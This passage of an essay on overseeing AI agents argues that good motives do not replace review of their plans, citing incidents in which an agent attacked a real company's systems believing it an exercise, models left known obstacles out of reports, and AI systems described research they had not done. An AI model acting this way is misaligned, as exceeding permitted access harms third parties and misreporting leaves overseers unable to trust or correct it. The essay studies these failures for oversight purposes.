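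Knowing what an agent is good at helps overseers decide which work to check most closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed without help at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. Overseers could reasonably spend more of their time on the code. But the 79% success rate doesn't identify which monitoring tasks went wrong, so someone still has to examine the work.

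### Competing motives and false information

Motives that are each acceptable can conflict. Anthropic wants its models to be both persistent with difficult tasks and cautious, and it is still training them to judge which a situation calls for. It also trained the released version of Mythos 5 with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Such a penalty can save people time, but it may also teach a model to guess in cases where it should ask. Anthropic has not linked this penalty to the incidents.

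Understanding motives helps more with conflicts than with any of the other failures, but overseers also need to know how strong each motive is in the situation at hand. The researchers who studied the maze agent knew that it was drawn to both the cheese and the corner, but they could not always predict which it would choose. Better information about the agent's beliefs or skills would not settle how many fish it should sacrifice for the farms. People can at least see the trade-off in the plan, and they may not know what they want until they see it.

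As Turner concedes, good motives offer little protection against lies, because a liar can exploit them. Someone who wanted the fish dead could give the lake agent forged test results showing that the microbe would save them. Reading the agent's beliefs would show that it trusted the results, but not that they were forged. Reviewing the plan helps only if the reviewer has another source of information.

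Opus 4.7's instructions falsely stated that it had no internet access, though nobody meant to deceive it. A reviewer who relied on those instructions might also have mistaken the company's website for part of the exercise.

### Harm that no single plan contains

Suppose the river can absorb ten releases a year and 21 lakes drain into it. Each agent could be well-meaning, skilled and right about its own lake, and the river would still be harmed if all 21 made a release in the same year. Examining any one agent or its plan would reveal nothing wrong, so someone has to add the plans together. Understanding motives could help with this if the agents are copies of one model, because overseers who can predict what one copy will do in a given situation can estimate what all of them will do.

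A 12-week study of 936 AI agents doing research showed a mild version of this. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that, without human direction, the agents clustered around small open models and minor variations on existing tests. Only 20% of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Each choice might have been reasonable on its own, but together they produced a narrow body of work.

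There is much less evidence of serious harm from the combined effect of many agents. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi mentions system failures in November 2026 that were officially attributed to overload from AI or to hurried security fixes, but openly doubts those explanations.

One agent's mistake can also mislead another. In the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", where "ctf" is short for capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. The next agent to break in could take such an account as proof that the company was part of the exercise. Near the end of its run, Opus 4.7 considered whether the exercise's creator had added one of the listed users as the answer.

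### Whether a well-meaning agent would check its own plans

Supporters of replacement can accept that good motives don't guarantee good plans, but reply that a capable agent with good motives will fix many of the flaws in its plans itself. If it cares about the fish, it has a reason to test the microbe, check its calculations and ask a biologist when it is unsure. It would also want outside evaluation, and reviewers could concentrate on honest mistakes because the agent would not be trying to deceive them.

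This reply assumes that the agent can tell when it might be wrong. In Turner's rough sketch of how a values-executor could plan, the agent starts with no plan, considers five changes at a time, and adopts one if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. These predictions come from the agent's own model of the world, so if that model is wrong about something, the agent may make the same error when it checks the plan as when it wrote it.

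For example, suppose that ten of 100 plans are flawed, six through careless slips and four through false beliefs. If the agent catches 80% of the slips but only 5% of the false beliefs, then on average 1.2 plans with slips and 3.8 with false beliefs remain. Checking halves the number of flawed plans, but about three-quarters of those left rest on false beliefs, which the agent is very unlikely to catch by checking again. Asking another copy of the same model to check may not help either, given that four runs of Opus 4.7 all attacked the same company.

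The agent also has to judge its own work fairly. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans, so a model that received a better plan from a reviewer might keep its own. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that advanced capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse.

Current models often check their work poorly. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems. Weak self-checking was among the most common faults, and 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a test of scientific integrity, mostly because they described work that the systems had not done. These figures call for some caution because GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and had also written 11 of the 21 that passed. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts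 on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

The study of 936 agents is more encouraging. The agents routinely corrected their own claims in public, and one withdrew its main result as soon as it found the mistake. But when they reviewed only a paper's text, they often missed errors in the code behind it. Running the code and examining the data revealed flaws that reading had missed. The agents therefore needed a way to find mistakes as well as the willingness to correct them.

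An agent that wants help must be able to ask for it and must describe its problems candidly. Opus 4.7 worked for hours without human involvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe agents that tried to invent a training method and achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a human method. They warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". Reviewers who relied on such reports would not know where the agent needed help.

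The reply still has some merit. Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its permission unprompted, but it admitted the mistake after one pointed question from outside. If an agent responds this way to such questions, evaluating its plans can be quick and cooperative. But someone other than the agent has to decide when to ask, because an agent that is confidently wrong won't know it needs help.

### Whether good motives last

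Overseers who approve an agent's motives also need those motives to stay the same. Turner expects reflection to improve them. The man who becomes abusive in one holiday home would avoid the house and also try to rid himself of the tendency, because his other values oppose it. This prediction about capable agents depends on which motives are active when they reflect. An agent under pressure to finish a task might decide to get rid of its caution instead.

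Further training can change an agent's tendencies without anyone intending it. When Anthropic measured biased reasoning in Claude Opus 5 at different stages of reinforcement learning, the average score fell from about 4.4 early on to 1.7 near the end, on a scale where 10 is worst. This was an improvement, but Anthropic had not been tracking the behaviour closely before the incidents, so a change for the worse could also have gone unnoticed.

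An agent can also move away from its goal during a single long task, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this over more than 100,000 tokens in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Every agent they tested drifted more when the task required it to adapt over a long period and something in its surroundings pushed it towards a different goal. They worry that an agent might pursue a means, such as making money, as if it were the goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

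These agents received their goals as instructions, so drift doesn't prove that their underlying motives changed. An agent might always have tended to continue whatever it had recently been doing, and followed the instruction only while it was new. Anthropic's finding that reminders about scope lose much of their effect within three turns fits this explanation. Overseers who knew about such a tendency could predict the drift, but a short test would be unlikely to reveal the tendency.

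A model's account of its situation can also change abruptly during a task. Late in Mythos 5's run, the share of answers in which it acknowledged possible real-world harm jumped from near zero to about 40% after it replaced its earlier work with a summary. The runs in Anthropic's investigation lasted 10 to 34 hours, so auditors would need to test agents over similar periods. They would also need to repeat the tests after any further training.
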